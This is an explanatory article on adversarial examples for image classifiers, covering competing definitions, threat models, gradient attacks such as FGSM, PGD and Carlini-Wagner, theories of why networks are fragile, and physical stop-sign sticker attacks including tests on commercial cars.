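# Adversarial examples in deep learning: what counts as one, and what the attacker needs

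## What an adversarial example is and how attacks are described

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has built to make a trained machine-learning model give an output it should not. The usual example is a photograph whose pixels the attacker has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image-recognition model labels it as something else. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for such pictures, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave the message readable.

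In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) says he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping with the 2013 paper, and that the field has no standard definition of it. Existing definitions disagree even about simple cases, such as a man wearing a wig in front of a face-recognition camera. An attack on one very small model helps show where the definitions differ.

### A classifier for 3s and 7s

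Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked about the simplest image classifier there is. It takes a picture of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard research collection, and decides whether the digit is a 3 or a 7. The picture is 28 pixels by 28, so the model's input is a list x of 784 numbers, each between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). The model itself is another list of 784 numbers, the weights w, plus one spare number b. It multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds everything up:

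z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The sum z is the logit, the raw score a model gives a possible output. Suppose a positive logit means 7 and a negative one means 3. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit into the probability that the digit is a 7. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of 3 gives about 95%. Classifiers with more classes compute one logit per class and output the class with the highest logit.

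Training finds the weights. It needs pictures already labeled with the right answers and a loss, which is a number for how badly the model did on a picture. Here the loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is 1 for a 7 and −1 for a 3. It is near zero when the logit z is large and has the right sign, and it rises as the logit moves in the wrong direction. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The finished model got 1.6% of the 3s and 7s wrong.

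An attacker can apply the same calculation to the picture, holding the weights fixed, so that the gradient gives one slope per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raised the loss. In a model this simple, the sign of each weight determines that direction, so a picture of a 7 gets less ink where the weight is positive and more where it is negative, and a picture of a 3 gets the reverse. This shifts the logit by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the average absolute value is m, the shift is 784εm, or 196m at the ε of 0.25 that they used. No pixel changed very much, but all 784 changes shifted the logit in the same direction, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

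Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had size m and each pixel moved by 0.25 up or down on a coin toss, the typical shift in the logit would be 0.25 × √784 × m, which is 7m, a twenty-eighth of the shift the attacker gets.

Deep networks pass the numbers through many layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them, so a single step along the gradient only approximates the most damaging change. That approximation is often good enough. A deeper network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked with the same ε got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. Perturbations designed to cause errors also still do more damage than random noise. On one network with two hidden layers, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, while perturbations built for that network, averaging 0.058, caused an error on every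 image.

### Three definitions

The narrow definition comes from that 2013 paper. An adversarial example, on this account, is an image that the model classified correctly until someone added an imperceptibly small, non-random change. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, give the formal version, which they describe as often the most intuitive and widely accepted. For a model h and an input x with true label y, the altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

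h(x) = y,  ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  h(x′) ≠ y.

The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the perturbation's size as a single number, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. Most work on images uses one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L₂ norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′. The attack on the 3s and 7s changes every pixel by 0.25, so its perturbation has an L∞ norm of 0.25 and an L₂ norm of 7. This perturbation is plainly visible, though Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read such digits easily.

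Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers keep the budget small because they assume a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the original's label still holds and any other answer is an error. The narrow definition is still in everyday use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states it in almost the same terms as Mu and Lim, and *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies it to a model for medical scans.

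Researchers disagree on the details of this definition. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers require the model to have handled the original correctly, while others require only that the output change. Mu and Lim ask whether the original counts as the adversarial example under the formal definition if the model misreads it but gets a close neighbour right. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) describe three variants, in which the new output must differ from the old output, from the true label of the new input, or from the true label of the original. They consider the three nearly equivalent in practice, because the classifiers people study are usually right and small changes rarely alter the true label.

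The broad definition does not require a small change to an input. OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), by Goodfellow and five co-authors, defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted this definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) on the ground that what matters is who supplied the input, which need not be special in itself. Goodfellow adds that a mistake is a departure from correct behaviour, which human perception only approximates, since people fall for optical illusions too. He also says that the attacker need not succeed. If success were part of the definition, every model would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples, and researchers could not use that rate to compare defences.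 The EU's AI Act has nearly the same wording, listing "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the threats to high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*).

A third definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that are similar to the original but "alter the model predictions to the attacker's choices". Like the narrow definition, this one requires the modified input to resemble the original. It also requires the attacker to choose the new output, which neither of the other definitions does.

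| Input | Narrow | Broad | NIST's main definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd photo that a model misreads by accident | No | No | No |
| An odd photo that someone took in order to fool the model | No | Yes | No |
| An image that random noise pushes into a wrong label | Yes by the formula, no by the 2013 wording | Only if an attacker added the noise to cause a mistake | Only if the attacker chose that label |
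| A disguise worn to fool face recognition | No | Yes | No by the text, yes by NIST's own examples |

Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model of the day tagged the picture only as "material". Goodfellow counts the photo as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the identical picture for no particular reason, the model's tag would be an ordinary error. So under the broad definition, two identical files can differ in status because they were made for different reasons. This makes it hard to classify an input by inspecting it, but security people are used to the idea. A wrong password isn't an attack, for example, if the account's owner typed it after forgetting the right one. The narrow definition and NIST's both exclude the apple photo because nobody altered an earlier picture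 to make it.

Noise is a problem for the formula, which has no term for where a perturbation came from, so noise from faulty camera electronics can satisfy it. Under the broad definition, however, an attacker who adds static hoping to cause an error has made an adversarial example even if the model's output is still correct.

A disguise has no clear original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who uses makeup or prosthetics to pass as another person. The attacker's bare face is a starting point of sorts, but the camera never saw it, so its distance from the disguised face doesn't matter. NIST's main definition requires similarity, which seems to rule disguises out, but in practice its usage is closer to the broad definition. Vassilev and colleagues list masks and wigs among real-world evasion attacks, and they define evasion as the making of adversarial examples.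 One case is a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. Their glossary is also looser than their main text, requiring only a modified input that makes the model misclassify or misbehave.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

These definitions all leave open how strong the attacker is. A threat model specifies this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

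Attacks can be untargeted or targeted, depending on what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label y and succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a label t that the attacker picked in advance, such as "ostrich" in the 2013 attack, and succeeds only if the model outputs that label, f(x′) = t. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer. For other classifiers, the difference can determine whether an attack is useful. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to enter a building secured by face recognition gains nothing by passing for a random stranger and has to pass for someone with access.

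Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested networks trained on images at four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They found that targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong output, needed only modestly more distortion than attacks that accept any wrong output, and that the gap narrowed as the images grew. Biggio and Roli warn that "targeted" has a different meaning in older security writing, where it describes an attack aimed at particular users or samples, whatever wrong output results.

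Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model's design and weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights. Authors disagree on whether white-box access also includes the training data. Gilmer and colleagues include it, as do Biggio and Roli. Carlini and colleagues require complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and mention training data only as something a black-box attacker might have. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in their general definition, but mention only architecture and parameters in their section on white-box evasion. The narrower definition is enough for building a perturbation, because the gradient at a pixel can be computed from the weights, the input and the label without the training data.

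"Black-box" is even vaguer. Goodfellow complains that papers use the term inconsistently and says they should specify how much access the attacker has. Attackers may see probabilities or only the winning label, and the number of inputs they may send can vary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can avoid most of those queries by building adversarial examples against a surrogate model that the attacker holds and relying on transfer, the tendency of such examples to work on models they were not built for. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker of an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels, and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

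The last part of an attack's description is what the attacker can do. In the narrow setting, a norm and a budget specify this completely. In other settings, the limits depend on the attacker's goal. Altered malware must still do its damage, and a pirated boxing match must stay watchable, though viewers will tolerate odd cropping. Gilmer and colleagues sort the permitted inputs into five kinds, ranging from undetectable changes to any input at all. Some attackers can also poison the training data, for instance by planting a backdoor that a later input triggers.

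### Forcing an output and extracting a secret

Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by the harm the attacker intends. An integrity violation forces a model to perform badly at its intended task and to produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, such as the training data, weights or architecture. In traditional computer security, much of this would be called a breach of confidentiality. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service, for example through inputs that increase a model's energy use and computing time. For generative systems, such as chatbots, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions set by the system's owner.

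Adversarial examples count as integrity attacks, while extraction attacks, which aim to learn about a model's weights, design or training data, count as privacy attacks. The AI Act also lists confidentiality attacks separately from adversarial examples.

In a targeted attack, the attacker knows the desired output in advance. An attacker who wants the label "ostrich" can write it into the loss before starting and can easily check whether the attack worked. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an attacker tries to recover a stranger's social security number from a language model's training text, and can't write the number into a loss because they don't know it. Extraction also doesn't require the model to make a mistake. An attacker can copy a classifier by sending it ordinary pictures and recording the labels, all of which may be correct. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction as often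 a step towards other attacks, because the copy can serve as a surrogate for building adversarial examples.

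## Images that a network was made to call ostriches (2013)

Szegedy and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so slightly that the change is hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture they displayed "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The name "adversarial examples" comes from these pictures. The attack was white-box because they had AlexNet's weights, and targeted because they picked the label in advance. Security researchers also used a similar gradient search against filters for malicious PDF files in 2013, but the ostrich pictures brought the problem to the attention of people who build neural networks.

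### Searching for the smallest change

Let x be the original image, written as a list of m numbers between 0 and 1. Let r be the perturbation and l the label the attacker wants, and let f(x) stand for the label the network gives x. Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a minimization problem:

minimize ‖r‖₂  subject to  f(x + r) = l  and  x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The solution is the closest image to x, in straight-line distance, that the network labels l. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so that the result is a valid image.

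The condition f(x + r) = l makes the problem hard. Labels don't change gradually. Almost every small change to a photo of a dog leaves the label at "dog", so a search that looks only at labels has no way to tell whether it is getting closer to "ostrich". The loss for the label "ostrich" does change gradually, and it has a gradient. So Szegedy and colleagues dropped the condition on the label and put the loss into the quantity to minimize:

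minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l)  subject to  x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The number c sets how heavily the formula penalizes changes to the image. If c is very high, the penalty for any change outweighs the improvement in the loss, so the best r is zero and the network still outputs "dog". If c is close to zero, changes are barely penalized, and the network outputs "ostrich" for an image that differs from the original more than it needs to. The attacker wants the highest c that still produces "ostrich", and can find it by trial, raising c after a success and lowering it after a failure. Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the minimum c that works, but this seems to be a slip, since low values of c in their formula allow large changes. For each c, they used a version of L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based algorithm, that keeps every value within fixed limits.

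The search would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. But a neural network's loss has many separate dips, and the search may settle in one that isn't the deepest. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues reported may therefore be larger than necessary.

### Ostriches, cars and digits

For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where n is the number of values in the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, this average is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues magnified the differences tenfold for display, and they say they chose the displayed images strictly at random.

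The attack that fooled AlexNet also worked on a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights, which had learned from some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. The detector stopped recognizing the cars in the altered images. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the attack fooled every network studied on every sample tried.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports more careful measurements on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a linear classifier and for a network with two hidden layers. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from no ink to full ink, left the digits barely legible to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

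Szegedy and colleagues found that a linear classifier could be made harder to fool, but it then made more mistakes on ordinary digits. They trained three linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The classifier with the weakest penalty got 7.4% of test digits wrong, and the attack needed a distortion of 0.062 to bring its accuracy on the training digits to zero. With the strongest penalty, the attack needed a distortion of 0.14, but the classifier got 20% of unaltered test digits wrong.

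Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the space of possible images. These pockets would be so improbable that ordinary test images never land in one, but so densely packed that every image has one nearby, much as every real number has a rational number near it. The researchers said they had no deep understanding of how often such pockets occur.

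Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a perturbation. The bounds for the eight layers run from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. Bounds this large allow a tiny change to become a large one, but Szegedy and colleagues point out that they don't show that any particular change will. A small enough product would have ruled out adversarial examples.

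### Why small changes are enough

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the pockets were not needed to explain adversarial examples. They proposed almost the opposite explanation, that networks behave too much like the simple weighted sum that separates 3s from 7s.

In a simple example, a model has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each input by 0.01. As with the digits, changes aligned with the weights add up, shifting the score by 1.0, while random changes mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.03. If the model starts out undecided between two classes, a shift of 1.0 raises the probability of one class from 50% to 73%, while a shift of 0.03 raises it only to 51%.

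Aligned moves typically shift the score √n times as much as random ones, where n is the number of inputs. The size of the weights doesn't affect this factor, which matters because models with more inputs usually have smaller weights. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 1/√n, moving every value by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the score by 3.9, while random moves typically shift it by 0.01. Nobody would notice a change of 0.01 in one pixel, and the total effect grows with the number of inputs even if the change per pixel stays the same.

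A deep network has no single list of weights to align with, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss in its place:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the true label, and the sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1. They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient, whereas the 2013 search needs many for every value of c. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deeper successor to AlexNet, gave a photograph by using an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. With an ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, a network mislabeled 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

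The nonlinear functions between a deep network's layers make it more powerful than a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues still call deep networks linear, arguing that designers deliberately choose functions that are close to linear because they make networks easier to train. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. As ε increased along the FGSM direction, the logits moved in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε. The paper also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near certain stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only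 1.2%. Such networks generalize poorly, so they were not a solution, but the low confidence fits the idea that linearity causes the confident mistakes.

Part of this picture now has a proof. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the family that AlexNet belongs to, with two classes and random weights. The core of their argument is short. With high probability, three things hold at a given image:

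- The score is no further from zero than some number a.
- The gradient of the score has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C of the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

An attacker who starts from a positive score and follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign and the label flips. Daniely and Mehalel show that a single step also works, with at least 95% probability. For typical images, the distance is on the order of the image's length, ‖x‖₂, divided by √n. Their proof covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. It doesn't explain what training does, but it shows that a network can be this fragile without learning anything strange.

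### Many small steps

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each one. Each step changed every pixel value by 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. After each step, they clipped the result so that no value was more than ε from the original. For example, if ε is 8 and a pixel starts at 100, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. If it reaches 108 and the next gradient points further up, it stays at 108. When ε was 8, they took 10 steps.

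Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a case of projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method for optimization under constraints:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any image outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, the projection is the same clipping that Kurakin and colleagues used. Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from random points within the budget, trying 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The attack ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which would make PGD a fair test of a defence.

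PGD also gave them a way to train networks. They looked for the weights that minimize the loss after an attacker has done their worst within the budget:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed r of J(θ, x + r, y) ]

In practice, this means running PGD on the training images and training on the results. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel value. At that budget, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists a standard network at 0% accuracy and one of the more robust networks at 71%. The 71% is an upper bound, because it counts an image as safe when a set of known attacks fails, and a better attack might succeed.

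Turning any of these methods into a targeted attack takes two changes. The attacker replaces the true label y with the target t, and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

untargeted: x + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))
targeted: x − α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

The ImageNet image collection has 1,000 classes, including several breeds of sled dog. An untargeted attack on it can succeed just by making a network mistake one breed for another. Kurakin and colleagues did not find such mistakes very interesting, so they also aimed for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for each image, which produces mistakes such as labeling a dog an airplane.

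The repeated attack was much stronger, even with this harder goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports error rates of 63% to 69% for one-step untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with budgets from 2 to 32 on the 255-point scale. Repeated steps toward the least likely class caused errors on more than 99% of images. Oddly, a larger budget did little to strengthen the one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and fell only slowly after that, when the perturbation was making the images unrecognizable to people too.

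### Three norms and the attacks of 2017

The 2013 search minimized the L₂ norm, while FGSM and its successors work within an L∞ budget. A third norm in common use, L₀, counts how many pixels have changed and ignores by how much. The three can rank the same perturbations very differently. Take a gray image of 100 pixels and two ways of altering it:

| Change to the image | L₀ | L₂ | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
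| Brighten 4 pixels by 0.5 each | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brighten all 100 pixels by 0.1 each | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two changes have the same L₂ norm, but only the second fits an L∞ budget of 0.2, and only the first fits an L₀ budget of 10. The best single step also depends on the norm. Under an L₂ budget, it follows the gradient itself, scaled to the allowed length, rather than just the gradient's signs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method.

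Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a targeted attack for each of the three norms. They went back to the 2013 formulation and changed the part that stands in for the label. Instead of the training loss, they used the gap between the highest logit of any other class and the logit of the target, and counted the gap as zero once the target was ahead:

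minimize ‖r‖ + c · max(highest other logit − target logit, 0)

Here c multiplies the second term, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works, which Carlini and Wagner found by binary search. In their comparison on MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the ordinary training loss also succeeded every time, but it needed about a quarter more distortion than the loss they chose.

This version works directly for L₂. The L₀ norm has no useful gradient, since a pixel has either changed or it hasn't. For L₀, Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the L₂ attack, froze a pixel that had contributed little, and repeated this until the attack failed. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so a search that reduces the change to one pixel tends to let the change to another grow, and then goes back and forth between the two. For L∞, Carlini and Wagner therefore penalized every change above a threshold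 and lowered the threshold each round.

All three attacks reached the chosen label on every image they tried. On Inception v3, a network that takes ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, the average perturbations were:

| Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ (pixels changed) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| L₂ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

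The easiest and hardest targets come from a sample of 100 classes per image. For a random target, the L₀ attack changed about 0.5% of the pixels. The L₂ figure is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 0.002 per value, less than a third of the change used in the ostrich images, though on a different network. Carlini and Wagner say they could get any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a value by 1/255, or about 0.004. Their averages support the claim for the easiest targets, but a random target required about one and a half times that change.

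On the same test, FGSM with a random target succeeded on only 2% of images, even with no limit on ε. An attack that took repeated steps succeeded on 99%.

These attacks also defeated defensive distillation, which had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence worked by training the network in a way that made its logits very large. In one of Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. At that scale, the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient of the loss to exactly 0, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the image. The adversarial examples still existed, and Carlini and Wagner found them for 100% of images by using the gradients of the logits, which had not been rounded to 0. Researchers now usually test defences with newer collections of attacks, such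 as AutoAttack, but a failed search for adversarial examples still does not show that a network is safe.

### What the linear argument leaves unexplained

Adversarial examples often fool more than one network, including networks trained on other data, and the networks often give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same task. If so, a linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network. When both were wrong about an altered digit, the linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behavior was a major cause of the agreement but not the only one.

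Linearity isn't enough to produce adversarial examples. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin point out that the boundary between two classes must also lie close to the images, which happens when it is tilted. For example, two groups of images might differ in overall brightness and hardly vary in some faint pattern. A linear classifier that relies on brightness alone puts its boundary midway between the groups. Another linear classifier might also give a huge weight to the faint pattern. It would do just as well on ordinary images, because the pattern is almost constant in them, but an attacker could flip its answer by adding a little of the pattern. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier and the one that assigns each image to the class with the closer average. They show that tilting can make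 adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without hurting accuracy.

Salvatore and colleagues count the success of repeated gradient steps as a weakness of the linear account. If a network were linear around an image, the gradient would be the same everywhere nearby, and recalculating it after each step would not help the attacker. Mądry and colleagues also found perturbations that raised the loss although they pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. In a linear network, such a change would lower the loss.

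Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear assumption directly and concluded that it is false. A ReLU network consists of many pieces, and it is exactly linear inside each one. They calculated every piece that lies on the straight line between an image and its FGSM version. If the assumption were true, the whole line would fit inside one piece, but it crossed many, and usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The network wasn't close to linear across those pieces either, since the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

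That may go too far. Carlini and Wagner also found that the target's logit rose almost steadily along the line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible because a gradient contains one slope for every pixel, and most of those slopes can change a great deal while the logit rises steadily along one particular line. So the linear argument can be a good guide to how far a score will move in the attacker's direction even if it describes the network around the image poorly.

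There is still no accepted explanation for adversarial examples, but two recent papers propose different ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to the way networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once, but the features then overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal in the feature the attacker is targeting. Small effects add up in the same way in the linear argument, but across pixels instead of features. In small artificial networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. Nobody knows how to adjust the overlap in a real network, so for a real image classifier Gorton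 and Lewis could test only whether training on adversarial examples reduced it, using an indirect measure.

Salvatore and colleagues address why a photograph of anything, as in the ostrich examples, should lie so close to images that a network assigns to another class. They looked at the set of all images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% probability, and estimated how many independent directions that set extends in. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the most directions possible is 3,072. For a standard network, the set for a class such as "cat" extended in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. Most of the set looks like static to a person. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so an attacker needs only a small change to move any image into it.

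Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, as this account predicts, though even the best still had about 250. But nobody had trained any of these networks to have smaller sets, so the smaller sets could be a by-product of whatever made the networks robust. Finding out would require training a network specifically to shrink them.

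## Stickers on a stop sign, and whether the change must be small

The ostrich attack depended on changes that people could hardly see. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put clearly visible black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This attack meets the broad definition of an adversarial example but not the 2013 one, which requires an imperceptible change.

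Eykholt and colleagues gave up on invisible changes for practical reasons. A camera on a moving car may not pick up a change of one or two brightness levels. An attacker also can't alter the scenery behind a sign, and printers don't reproduce colors exactly. So they made the stickers look like graffiti, which people often see on signs and ignore.

### Stickers that work from many angles

Each ostrich perturbation had to work in only one image. The stickers had to work in every image that a camera might take as a car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs from many distances and angles and in different light, and made more versions by cropping the photos and changing their brightness. They then searched for a single perturbation r that did well on average across the whole set:

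minimize λ‖M · r‖ₚ + P(r) + average over photos xᵢ of J(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · r), t)

J is the loss for the target label t, here "Speed Limit 45". M is a mask, equal to 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else. Tᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to match the sign in photo i. P(r) penalizes colors that a printer can't produce. For each color in the stickers, it multiplies the distances from that color to all the printable colors, which gives zero if the color matches one of them. λ sets the penalty for large changes, as c did in the 2013 attack.

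The researchers also used the search to help decide where to put the stickers. They first let it alter the whole sign, with a penalty on the sum of all the changes (the L₁ norm). This penalty leaves most of the sign unchanged and concentrates the changes where they most affect the classifier's output. They then shaped a mask to cover those places and ran the search again.

Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers of their own. One recognized 17 common US signs and was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. The other recognized German signs, with US stop signs swapped in, and was 95.7% accurate. The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees to the side). For the drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of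 images that produced the target label, which was a speed limit of 45 for the US classifier and 80 for the German one.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign, with subtle changes | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti | US | 66.7% | Not reported |
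| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were by a narrow margin. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the US classifier assigned a probability of 37% to "Speed Limit 45" and 31% to "Stop".

Eykholt and colleagues also had advantages that a vandal would probably lack. They had the classifiers' weights, though they argue that an attacker could get a close copy through an extraction attack. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame, as it had during the search. With looser, partly random crops, the art stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, and any wrong label is dangerous if it makes a car miss a stop sign.

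A real car must also use a program called a detector to find the sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports the finding stated in its title. Eykholt and colleagues say that an improved version of their method later fooled a detector.

### The same attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried such stickers on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the US. The manufacturers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so the attack had to rely on transfer. Wang and colleagues re-created three published methods, including the one from the stop-sign experiment, and built stickers against two surrogate detectors. They drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking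 structure. They were trying to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign so that the car never displayed it to the driver.

They tried each of 30 combinations of method, surrogate, car and sign three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, one of which used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas earlier tests on research models had averaged 51.6%, by Wang and colleagues' count.

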